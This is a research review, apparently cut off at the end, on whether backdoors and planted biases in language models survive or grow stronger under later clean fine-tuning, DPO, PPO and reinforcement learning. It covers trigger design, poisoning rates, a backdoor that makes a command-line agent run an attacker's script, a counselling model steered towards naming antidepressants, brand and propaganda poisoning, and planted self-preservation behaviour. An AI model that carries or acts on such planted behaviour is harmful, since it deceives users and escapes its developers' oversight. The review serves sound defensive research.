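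A planted bias is therefore more likely to survive if the later training data omit its topic, but its survival isn't guaranteed. Jagadeesh and colleagues deliberately used data that targeted broad traits, and their starting model had no planted political slant. Yan and colleagues also planted a slant so narrow that general fairness training might not affect it. One could test this by training the poisoned model on preference data that reward balanced answers about many public figures but never mention Biden.

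## Do planted opinions and product preferences survive clean alignment?

Apparently no one has published an experiment that trains a model on virtual prompt injection (VPI) or AutoPoison data and then applies clean DPO, RLHF or safety tuning, so predictions about how these poisons would fare are untested. The closest evidence is on product preferences and false beliefs that researchers planted during pretraining. In one study, some of these survived clean SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In a later study, most of a planted brand preference disappeared after clean SFT alone.

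### The missing test

Yan and colleagues never trained a poisoned model further, but they did poison one model that was already aligned, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It then gave negative answers about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the clean model. Asking for an unbiased answer in each prompt cut this to 12%, a much larger improvement than the same request made on Alpaca. So earlier alignment didn't prevent the slant, though it may have made the model better at following an instruction to avoid it. Later alignment could have a different effect, because it would act on a slant that already exists.

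Several other studies combine similar poisons with alignment methods, but in a different order or for a different purpose. *BackdoorLLM* adds its phrase-triggered version of VPI to Llama 2 chat models, which Meta had already aligned. Das and colleagues use DPO to plant a bias, then try to remove it with specialized defences instead of ordinary alignment. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini insert selected names into the preferred answers of a preference dataset, so the preference data itself is poisoned. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* reports AutoPoison's brand mentions after the poisoned SFT, but not after any later alignment training.

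A 7-billion-parameter model would be enough for the test, so cost doesn't explain the gap. Researchers have already run this kind of test on trigger-phrase backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), for example, simulated alignment cut a backdoor's success to almost zero in a model of about that size.

### A clean reward model and a poisoned chatbot

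In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test by running a simulation. Their attack makes a model mention a chosen target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, positively or negatively. It needs no trigger, and they describe AutoPoison as a special case of it. They added answers mentioning the target to the SFT data of an 11-billion-parameter model, at poisoning rates of 2.3% for one dataset and 5.1% for another.

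In their main experiments, Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned both the SFT data and the reward model's data. They then used best-of-N training, in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. To test an attack on the SFT data alone, they had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's answers. It chose few answers that mentioned the target until most of the candidates mentioned it. They conclude that developers could defend themselves by taking the SFT data and the reward model's data from different sources.

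That advice is sensible, but the simulation doesn't show that a clean reward model would remove the poison. Even a reward model indifferent to Coca Cola would choose few answers mentioning it when few candidates did, and many when most did. A reward model that filtered out the poison would make the name rarer among the chosen answers than among the candidates. Baumgärtner and colleagues also did not train the model on the chosen answers, so any effect of repeated training is unknown.

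Their head-to-head comparisons are more informative. Google's PaLM 2 rewrote each preferred answer to mention the target, and a clean reward model compared the rewrite with the original. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the rewrite won.

| Data behind the clean reward model | Positive mention | Negative mention |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (people's choices between an assistant's replies) | 30.5 | 13.9 |
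| SHP (votes on Reddit comments) | 62.1 | 67.4 |

On HH-RLHF, mentioning the target was a clear disadvantage, and a negative mention was worse than a positive one. This fits the prediction that preference training should weaken negative slants faster than positive ones. On the Reddit data, however, the rewrites won about two thirds of the time, whichever opinion they expressed. The originals were comments by Reddit users and the rewrites came from a language model, so the reward model's scores may have reflected the machine's style rather than the opinion. That advantage should mostly disappear in real preference training, where the poisoned model often writes all the candidates. But if its biased answers are better than its unbiased ones, selection can favour the bias, as Hahm and colleagues found with promotion and propaganda.

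### Preferences planted in pretraining

Of the studies closest to this question, only *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) takes planted opinions through both clean SFT and clean DPO. The team trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, about 5% of what fully trained versions of such models receive, and poisoned 0.1% of that text.

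The poison consisted of short conversations in which a user compares two things and the assistant always favours the same one. Fifty pairs were competing products, such as HP and Epson, with the favourite picked at random. Another 50 were factual comparisons that the assistant always got wrong, for example by saying that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, 40 for training and 10 for testing. The conversations imitated the chat formats of five existing models but not the format that the new models would later learn, because a real attacker wouldn't know it.

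Zhang and colleagues then applied clean SFT and clean DPO. Both stages used OpenAssistant, a public collection of helpful conversations, and HH-RLHF for safety. To measure what remained, they took each test question $x$ and compared the model's probabilities for two prepared answers, $y^{+}$ with the planted preference and $y^{-}$ with the opposite one. The shift is

$$\Delta=\Pr\big[\pi_{p}(y^{+}\mid x)>\pi_{p}(y^{-}\mid x)\big]-\Pr\big[\pi_{c}(y^{+}\mid x)>\pi_{c}(y^{-}\mid x)\big],$$

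where $\pi_p$ is the poisoned model, $\pi_c$ is a clean model with the same training otherwise, and $\Pr$ is the share of test cases in which the inequality holds.

The poisoned models still favoured the planted side after SFT and DPO, for both products and facts. The shifts were moderate, and Zhang and colleagues plotted them on a chart whose scale ends at 25 percentage points. After both stages, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up figures for their areas to support the claim.

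Zhang and colleagues also trained separate models for three triggered attacks. The most effective was a denial-of-service attack, which made the aligned models produce gibberish in up to 100% of their answers when a prompt contained the trigger. It still worked when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. Another trigger made models repeat their confidential prompts, and in models above 1 billion parameters it extracted more text than a handwritten attack did. A trigger for harmful compliance had no measurable effect on safety. In the first version of the paper, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) credited safety training with removing that backdoor, but they later explained that the models had never properly learned it.

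These comparisons don't show that DPO weakens preferences more than it weakens triggered backdoors. Gibberish after a rare string is easy to learn because nothing else in the data follows that string, whereas a planted claim about Everest is harder to learn because ordinary text contradicts it. The measures also differ, since one is a count of what the model writes and the other is a comparison of probabilities.

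The main limitation is that Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the preferences before SFT. They give only sample outputs for the base models, including one that recommends HP over Epson. A 15-point shift after DPO, for example, could therefore be nearly all of the original effect or a small remnant of it. They define "persistent" to mean only that a measurable difference from the clean model remains.

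The survival fits the argument about coverage. OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF presumably contain very few comparisons of printer brands or mountain heights, so DPO had few examples that would change those answers. But the measure may overstate how often users would see slanted answers. Wu and colleagues found that a model could rank a slanted answer first in nearly every pair and still seldom write one. The Texas answer shows that the aligned models do sometimes write the planted claim, but it doesn't show how often.

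### Propaganda in comment sections

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured planted preferences before and after SFT. They reused three of Zhang and colleagues' pairs: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with slanted answers, put 40 into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing.

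They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then applied clean SFT with the safety and chat data from Olmo 3, without preference optimization. The table shows the shift towards the planted brand, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size, when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. "Labelled" poison marks the speakers as "User" and "Assistant", while "plain" poison has no labels, like an ordinary comment.

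| Parameters | Labelled, base model | Labelled, after SFT | Share left | Plain, base model | Plain, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 17.7 | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 19.4 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 17.4 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 18.2 | −0.3 |

The base models learned the preference about equally well at every size, but the larger ones kept much less of it. With plain text, the two largest models kept almost none of it. Each score comes from only 60 test questions, so the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 points means little, but the overall decline is too large and regular to be chance.

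Some of the decline may come from the test format. Graf and colleagues questioned each base model in the same format as its poisoned data, but questioned each SFT model in its new chat format. A preference could remain in the weights but show up less in a format the poison never used. Larger models may also be better at separating web comments from conversations with a user, which would explain why their preferences faded more. Testing the SFT models in the original format as well would show how much SFT had removed.

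A change of format can also help the attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor with a trigger rarely worked in the base model, which didn't yet know the chat format, but emerged during SFT. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it succeeded in 92.0% of tests after SFT and 91.3% after DPO. So SFT doesn't generally erase what a model learned in pretraining, and the losses in the table may be specific to preferences without a trigger, or to the small models tested there.

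At lower poisoning rates the base models learned less, but SFT narrowed the difference. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens gave a shift of 11.2 points before SFT and 2.3 after it, almost the same final result as a hundred times as much poison. These lower rates are also the more realistic ones. Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that a comment posted on a random web page ends up in training data by multiplying three probabilities:

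$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013.$$

About 3.4% of pages have comments, 71.9% of inserted comments survive text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting documents pass the quality filters. An attacker who tried every page could therefore reach about 0.13% of documents, roughly twice the share that comes from Wikipedia. But poisoning in the training experiments is measured in tokens, not documents, and the average planted comment has fewer than 40 words. If each page had a thousand words, comments planted in 0.13% of documents would make up only about 0.005% of the text.

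Zhang and colleagues found a lasting preference in models of 1 billion parameters and more, while Graf and colleagues found almost none at similar sizes after a shorter sequence of training. Both used the same kind of comparison, so the measure probably isn't the reason. Zhang and colleagues used several chat formats, which might help a preference carry over to a new one, and they tested 100 pairs, while Graf and colleagues tested three. The clean SFT data also differed. A direct comparison would have to vary these differences one at a time. No result so far shows that adding DPO makes a planted preference last longer.

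### What ordinary DPO does to brand recommendations

Even without poisoned data, preference training changes which brands a model recommends. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend one and say which they would pick. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand. For example, models most often named Nike but picked Brooks, and named McDonald's but picked Chick-fil-A.

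To find out when this preference develops, Parikh tested three series of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Each model chose from a list that included the brand most models name and the one they pick. The table shows how strongly each model favoured the picked brand over the named one after SFT, and how much DPO changed this. A score of 50% means no preference.

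| Model | After SFT | Change during DPO (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 52% | +24 | 16 to 33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 58% | +11 | 6 to 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 57% | +16 | 7 to 25 |

SFT itself had made little consistent difference. After it, one model favored the picked brand slightly more than its base version did, and the other two favored it slightly less.

The preference data contained hardly any examples that could have taught these choices directly. Parikh searched OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The preferred answer recommended the picked brand in three pairs, and the rejected answer did so in one. The search covered only explicit recommendations, so the data could still contain indirect associations.

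DPO changed other tastes in the same way. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Parikh suspects that models pick up such tastes from the models that judge or write the preference data. Tulu 3 provides some support for this. The preferred answers in its preference data were the ones GPT-4o rated highest, and DPO moved its choices towards GPT-4o's favourite brands by 8 points (interval 2 to 14). The OLMo models showed no clear movement towards the brands favoured by Qwen, which wrote many of their preferred answers.

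This is a problem for a strict version of the coverage argument, under which preference data that doesn't mention brands should not change brand preferences. Shifts of 11 to 24 points are about as large as those that poisoning produced in Graf and colleagues' base models. General preference training could therefore disturb a planted brand preference even when its data never mentions the brand.

The direction of the change would depend on the brand. Across all 42 categories, DPO tended to raise brands that were less obvious choices for the base model, although the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.23. DPO might therefore weaken a planted preference for McDonald's but strengthen one for a specialist running shoe. This is speculative, because the models Parikh tested weren't poisoned, and recommending a restaurant on request is different from bringing up McDonald's in an answer about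 software.

Here too, the result can depend on whether one measures probabilities or the brands a model writes. In Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B, the two changed roughly in line with each other. In OLMo 3 7B, the probabilities changed during DPO, but the brands it wrote hardly changed until reinforcement learning.

The missing test on AutoPoison therefore requires a clean model that goes through the same DPO. Otherwise, a change in the model's general taste could look as if DPO had removed or strengthened the poison. Zhang et al. and Graf et al. both include this control. Zhang et al. also picked the favoured products at random, so a taste the models share should strengthen about as many planted preferences as it weakens.

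### How good a substitute is pretraining poison?

There are three reasons to expect poison planted during instruction tuning to last better. It doesn't have to get through a clean SFT stage, where Graf and colleagues saw most of the shift disappear. The attacker plants it in the same chat format that users will use, so it can't be lost in a change of format. It also competes with less clean text on the same topic. Pretraining data contains a great deal about Biden, but Alpaca's clean SFT data hardly mentioned him, and the model was trained on the planted answers after all the pretraining text.

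The amount of poison suggests the opposite. Zhang and colleagues used about 100 million tokens to plant 100 preferences. If they divided those tokens evenly among the 4,000 training questions, each question got around 25,000, so the model trained on the same short exchange hundreds of times. The 520 planted answers about Biden had fewer than 100 words each, or roughly a thousandth as much text in total. A habit learned from so little data might be easier to overwrite, although 520 varied examples can teach a general habit better than many copies of the same ones.

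The planted behaviours differ too. A preference for HP over Epson is a definite claim that the model either favours or doesn't, whereas a slant against Biden affects which points a long answer makes and the tone throughout. Raters might tolerate or penalize such a slant differently from a choice between two names. None of the pretraining studies planted a political slant of this kind.

The results of Zhang and colleagues make it more likely that a narrow slant planted by VPI would survive DPO on general data, since the preferences they planted were also narrow and the later data probably seldom covered them. The results don't show how much of the slant would survive. The 40% and 14% that remained in Graf and colleagues' smallest and largest models can't serve as an estimate, because they describe the effect of clean SFT on an earlier poison, whereas VPI introduces the poison during SFT.

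Results on pretraining poison are a poor guide to how AutoPoison would fare in later training. The preferences planted in pretraining appear only when someone asks for a comparison, while AutoPoison adds a brand to answers on any subject, so later training has far more chances to affect it. *Best-of-Venom* used a poison more like AutoPoison's, but its simulation doesn't show whether a clean reward model would give answers that mention the brand lower scores or score them the same as other answers.

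## Why does clean preference training remove some planted behaviours and leave others?

Clean preference training has had very different effects on several other planted behaviours. Clean DPO and PPO almost eliminated a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, but clean DPO barely affected one that made a command-line agent run an attacker's script. None of these experiments used virtual prompt injection or AutoPoison data, though two of them planted something close to an advertisement. They therefore serve only as comparisons, but they allow a rough check of the prediction that preference training removes a behaviour when the training data contain examples that oppose it.

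### A jailbreak backdoor and harmlessness data

Sanderson and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor rather than a sentiment or brand poison. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on Alpaca examples mixed with refusals of harmful requests. With 90 of the refusals poisoned, the models complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger phrase and almost none that didn't.

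The researchers then trained the poisoned models with clean DPO or clean PPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. To measure what was left of the attack, they added the trigger phrase to 250 new harmful requests and inspected the answers. Attack success fell to near zero in every model with either method. The main DPO runs started from models trained on only about 22 poisoned examples, but DPO also brought attack success to zero in the smallest model when it had been trained on 180.

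This count treats a nonsensical answer as a failed attack, so a badly damaged model would look safe. Such damage is unlikely to explain the result, because Sanderson and colleagues also scored the answers with a clean reward model. After clean DPO, the scores were about the same with the trigger as without it, and they matched those of an unpoisoned model.

The harmlessness preferences directly oppose this payload (the behaviour that the trigger sets off), because raters tended to mark compliance with harmful requests as worse. The models had also been trained on more than 4,000 clean refusals during SFT, so preference training only had to extend this refusal behaviour to requests with one extra sentence.

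The preference data apparently needs to oppose the planted behaviour only on average. In one HH-RLHF pair that Sanderson and colleagues reprint, the preferred reply repeats doubts about the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines, while the rejected one calls the vaccines proven safe. Pairs like this didn't prevent the overall result.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training deactivated the backdoor without erasing it, because the backdoor reappeared when they poisoned the preference data too. However, in a three-stage test, a round of clean DPO largely prevented later poisoned PPO from bringing it back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a stricter test of removal, which is to keep fine-tuning the model, both on data that target the suppressed behaviour and on benign data.

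### An advertisement and preferences about mathematics

Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, poisoned the training data of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They changed only the reasoning in the training examples, not the questions or the correct answers. In one attack, the reasoning for some organic chemistry problems referred to a fictional textbook. Ten such examples among 1,000 led a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to recommend the book in 79% of its answers about chemistry study materials and in none of its answers on other topics.

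This is content injection triggered by a topic, but the method differs from AutoPoison and virtual prompt injection. The model's training data contained no poisoned answers to questions about study materials.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested DPO on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They don't specify the payload for this test, but it was probably an advertisement, because the attack succeeded 60% of the time before DPO, while their attempt to plant a false belief about chemistry succeeded only 43% of the time even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

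| | Attack success | GPQA (science questions) | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 60% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| After one pass of DPO | 56% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| After two passes of DPO | 51% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

The drop in attack success from 60 to 51 could easily be chance, because each rate comes from only 100 test questions. The damage to mathematics is much clearer, because the score fell by 12.6 points on a test of 500 problems. If both changes are real, DPO removed about 15% of the planted behaviour and 20% of the model's mathematical performance.

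Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the preferred solutions reason differently from the poisoned training set, so the model unlearned some of everything it had learned from that set. That would be a general disruption rather than a targeted correction of the advertisement, since pairs of mathematics solutions presumably never contrast an answer that promotes a textbook with one that doesn't.

Clean supervised fine-tuning didn't remove the behaviour either. The team fine-tuned a poisoned 14-billion-parameter model for three more passes on a clean reasoning dataset as large as the poisoned one, and the success rate went from 81% to 80%. The same kind of training did remove most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models, so its effect evidently depends on how and when the behaviour was planted.

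### English safety preferences and a Chinese counsellor

Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, poisoned a model that acts as a psychological counsellor. When a user types a Chinese phrase meaning "extremely desperate", as a distressed user might well do, the model steers them towards medication. Two of the three attacks end with the model recommending a specific antidepressant by name, which is close to content injection, although the payload isn't a commercial brand. The attacks aren't sentiment steering, but as in virtual prompt injection, the person who sets off the trigger is also the victim.

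To test the effect of later training, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on 4,759 Chinese counselling dialogues plus 500 poisoned ones. They then applied either DPO or PPO, using 10,000 English examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which one of two answers is marked as safer. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Attack | Before | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
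| Names an antidepressant in the next reply | 84.33 | 85.07 | 50.75 |
| Names one in the third reply, after preparing the user | 66.42 | 66.42 | 49.25 |
| Keeps steering towards treatment over 15 replies | 87.06 | 83.03 | 76.99 |

In the first attack, a reply counted as a success only if two language models agreed that it named an antidepressant. Across 134 test conversations, DPO raised the number of successes from 113 to 114, while PPO reduced it to 68.

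The third row is harder to interpret because its definition of success is broad. It includes advising a desperate user to see a counsellor, which a good clean model would often do. When Xia and colleagues gave a clean model the same conversation histories, 59.65% of its replies also counted as successes. The poison therefore accounts for about 27 of the 87 points, so PPO's 10-point reduction may be a larger share of the planted effect than 10 out of 87.

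It is unclear how much the safety preference data discouraged this payload. Naming an antidepressant to a stranger in distress is poor practice, but it may not resemble the harms that safety data cover. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, rejected only 5 of 1,000 poisoned dialogues from the first two attacks. Llama Guard, another classifier, blocked about a third of the trained model's replies in which the first attack succeeded. Some preference pairs might therefore penalize similar advice, but probably not many, and all the pairs are in English.

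The same preference data had almost no effect through DPO and a substantial one through PPO, so the content of the data can't be the whole explanation. PPO trains on the model's own answers, and this may have changed the model's general manner more than DPO did. PPO may also simply have made the model a worse counsellor. Xia and colleagues measured counselling quality after poisoning but don't report it after DPO or PPO.

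An English version of the first attack succeeded 95.52% of the time. Training the model from that attack on the same English preferences would show how much of the survival was due to the change of language.

### A backdoor that outlasted three later stages

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived clean safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) extends this finding to poison planted much earlier, during pretraining. Its payload is a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script on the user's computer, not a sentiment or brand poison.

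The team trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". A user could include such a path in a request without any help from the attacker.

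The headline success rate for the largest model is 92.7% after all three stages. The team sampled 32 answers to each request and counted the request as a success if at least one contained the command. This measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes the backdoor look more consistent than it is. If the model had a 5% chance of producing the command in each answer, a request would still count as a success 81% of the time.

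| Largest model, file-path trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 32 answers | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Success per answer | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |

By both measures, DPO and reinforcement learning left the backdoor almost unchanged. The second measure is better for comparison with the other studies. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, tested 250 requests, and even if none had succeeded, the true success rate could be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker making 32 attempts would have a 28% chance of succeeding at least once. A "near zero" rate in their experiments therefore doesn't mean that a persistent attacker would always fail.

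The later training contained little that could discourage the attacker's command. The DPO stage used 9,369 safety pairs from HH-RLHF, which compare conversational replies and presumably include no malicious shell commands. The reinforcement learning stage was much closer in subject, with 200 command-line tasks. But in tests on ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command without the trigger, so if none of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, there was no malicious command to penalize.

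### How the cases compare

The table uses the first counselling attack, which has the clearest definition of success, and the per-answer rate for the command backdoor.

| Study | Payload | Planted in | Later clean training | Opposing examples | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | SFT | DPO or PPO on harmlessness | Many | Over 90% to near 0% |
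| Chaudhari and colleagues | Probably an advertisement | SFT | DPO on mathematics | Probably none | 60% to 51% |
| Xia and colleagues | Naming an antidepressant | SFT | DPO on English safety data | Few, if any | 84% to 85% |
| Xia and colleagues | Naming an antidepressant | SFT | PPO on English safety data | Few, if any | 84% to 51% |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Running an attacker's command | Pretraining | DPO on safety data, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks | Probably none | 49% to 51% |

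The only payload that almost disappeared is the one the later data clearly opposed. That fits the prediction, but the studies differ in many other ways, and a single case of removal isn't enough to confirm it.

The most useful comparison is between the jailbreak backdoor and the counselling backdoor. Both experiments included an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, planted the behaviour during fine-tuning and used a fixed phrase as the trigger. Their DPO settings were nearly the same, with $\beta=0.1$, the same learning rate and one pass through the data. Yet DPO almost eliminated the jailbreak backdoor and left the counselling backdoor intact. Whether the preference data opposed the planted behaviour can explain this difference, but model size, planting stage and the strength of the DPO penalty can't.

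Language could instead explain the difference, since only the counselling preferences were in a different language from the attack. The amount of poison could also explain it. Xia and colleagues trained on 500 poisoned dialogues three times, while the Llama model that Sanderson and colleagues used for DPO had been trained only once on about 22 poisoned examples. Behaviour learned so briefly may be easier to remove. But in Thought-Transfer, the poison made up only 1% of a small dataset, and the behaviour mostly survived DPO in the same language as the attack.

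A second comparison holds the source of the preferences roughly constant. Safety pairs from HH-RLHF removed the jailbreak backdoor but had no effect on the command backdoor. However, the DPO stage for the command-line agents was gentler, with a fifth of the learning rate Sanderson and colleagues used and twice the $\beta$. These settings could explain some of the difference.

No study in the table trains copies of the same poisoned model on preferences that don't oppose the payload, which would be the most direct control. For the jailbreak backdoor, those preferences could come from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, after removing any pairs with harmful requests. If this training also brought the attack's success rate to near zero, almost any further training would be enough to remove the backdoor, and opposing the payload would matter much less than the table suggests.

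### Model size and planting stage

Larger models learned the command backdoor better. After SFT, at least one of 32 answers contained the command for 14.2% of requests in the smallest model, 55.9% in the middle one and 92.0% in the largest. DPO changed these rates by little more than a percentage point at any size. The larger models ended with a stronger backdoor because they had a stronger one before DPO, rather than because DPO was less effective on them.

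Sanderson and colleagues likewise found near-total removal in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. These ranges overlap, so size alone can't explain why one backdoor disappeared and the other stayed. All of these models are much smaller than leading ones, though, and the pattern could change at larger scales.

Behaviours planted during fine-tuning can survive later training, as the advertisement and the counselling backdoor did, while some planted in pretraining don't, such as Graf and colleagues' brand preferences. The form of the poison may matter more than the stage at which it is planted. When the command-line team planted documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, 92.7% of requests succeeded at least once after all the later training. When they planted sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, only 3.2% did.

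The researchers suggest that prose gives the model a belief, which later training doesn't correct, while demonstrations teach a response that clean conversations can overwrite. Virtual prompt injection and AutoPoison both teach by demonstration, so their effects would seem easy to overwrite. But the rate for sample conversations had already fallen to 3.3% after SFT, and DPO didn't reduce it further. The result is therefore weak evidence of how DPO would affect poison planted during SFT.

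### When the trigger gets in the way

Opposing examples also have to affect the model's behaviour when the trigger is present, even though clean data normally don't contain the trigger. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that simple realignment can remove many backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It also describes work by Cao and colleagues, who found that when the trigger is short, the harmful request still dominates the model's internal activity, so safety training on similar requests changes the same pathway and overwrites the backdoor. A longer trigger can dominate the activity instead, which makes the backdoor more likely to last.

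The result for the jailbreak backdoor may therefore depend on its trigger, a single short sentence that gave the harmlessness data a good chance of carrying over to triggered requests. With a different trigger, the same payload might have survived the same opposing examples. The command-line study doesn't test this, because its later data didn't oppose the payload for either the file-path or the rare-string trigger. DPO left both backdoors in place, although the rare-string backdoor was already much weaker, at 2.2% of answers after SFT.

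This problem shouldn't arise for a slant on Joe Biden, because the topic is the trigger. Preference pairs that reward balanced answers about Biden would contain the trigger, so the training would not have to generalize from requests without it.

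## Can preference optimization or reinforcement learning strengthen a planted bias?

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning can both strengthen a planted bias if biased answers tend to score better than unbiased ones. Researchers have shown this for a planted keyword and for a planted habit of calling an outside tool, but not for virtual prompt injection (VPI) or AutoPoison. Biased answers can score better because of another feature that accompanies the bias, even if the scoring doesn't favour the bias itself.

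### A model that gives better answers when it is biased

Hahm and colleagues use "alignment tampering" to mean that a model being aligned influences its own preference data and so strengthens an unwanted behaviour. This can happen because developers often build preference pairs from the model's own answers.

To create such a model, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers that GPT-4.1-mini had written in two styles. The biased answers were accurate and safe but used the word "AI" in almost every sentence. The unbiased answers told the user to do something harmful, without a warning. The model learned to use each style about half the time when a prompt contained the common phrase "can you", and mostly the harmful style otherwise. In tests, 42.4% of its answers were biased with the phrase and 11.8% without it.

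The attacker in this set-up has far more power than in VPI or AutoPoison, because they write all the fine-tuning data and deliberately make the unbiased answers bad.

### How quality labels become a preference for a word

The researchers then ran ordinary preference training. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. Only the best answer was biased in 41.2% of the pairs (about 2,110), while only the worst was biased in 0.12% (6 pairs).

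GPT-4.1 chose the biased answers in the training pairs because the alternatives were harmful, not because it favoured the word "AI". When two answers had similar content, it chose the one without the word 79.4% of the time. Twenty people who labelled answers to 1,000 of the prompts produced a similar imbalance, with 36.1% of pairs favouring the bias and 1.3% opposing it.

Next, Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's choices. The labels don't record the reason for a choice, and when only one of the two answers contained "AI", GPT-4.1 nearly always chose that answer. The reward model therefore learned to treat the word as a sign of quality. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, even though GPT-4.1 was biased against the word itself.

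In the last step, the researchers optimized the language model against these preferences with PPO and DPO, and both methods raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to about 100%. The PPO runs had a very weak penalty for drifting from the starting model ($\beta=0.001$), but DPO reached the same result with the more usual value of 0.1. Answer quality, as rated by GPT-4.1, also improved greatly, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training had succeeded.

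The model also used the word when the trigger phrase, "can you", was absent. Only about a fifth of prompts in HH-RLHF, the source of the test prompts, contain that phrase, but the word appeared in nearly 100% of answers. This would make the attack harder to hide, because anyone who read a few answers would notice the word.

Hahm and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. The word appeared in 20% of answers when $N$ was 1 and in 60% of the chosen answers when $N$ was 16. For a version built on Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 24.4% to 78.2%.

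### Brands and propaganda

The same team planted nine other biases: promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike; propaganda for sexism, populism and militarism; and three behaviours, such as self-preservation, that could help an AI system pursue almost any goal. All nine became more common under best-of-N sampling. The team did not run PPO or DPO on any of them, so the figure of nearly 100% applies only to the keyword.

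PPO and DPO would probably have strengthened the brand promotion too, because the preference data were about as lopsided. In 37% to 39% of pairs, only the preferred answer promoted the brand, while in less than 0.2% only the rejected answer did. But these results don't show that raters tolerate advertising or propaganda in a good answer. For instance, the planted sexism consisted of claims that women are superior to men, and GPT-4.1 mostly compared it with harmful instructions. A rater that chose the propaganda over harmful instructions might still reject it in favor of an ordinary, competent answer.

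### How much better do the biased answers have to be?

Hahm and colleagues varied the quality gap and repeated the best-of-N test for the keyword. For the small gap, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the harmful answers to include "AI" and made them only slightly better. For the last version, it wrote both kinds of answer to the same neutral standard.

| Quality advantage of biased answers | Pairs favouring the bias | Pairs opposing it | Bias rate, one answer → best of 16 |
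|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 41.2% | 0.12% | 20% → 60% |
| Small | 22.6% | 0.66% | 11.0% → 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.7% | 9.2% | No increase |

The amplification disappeared when the quality advantage did, which is strong evidence that the link between bias and quality caused it. Without the advantage, more pairs counted against the bias than for it, presumably because a pointless mention of AI makes an otherwise equal answer slightly worse. A small advantage was enough to cause amplification because a pairwise label is the same for a narrow win as for a clear one.

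Even without a trigger, best-of-16 sampling raised the bias rate from 45.4% to 97.2% in a model trained to mix the two styles on all prompts.

### A reward model from elsewhere doesn't prevent it

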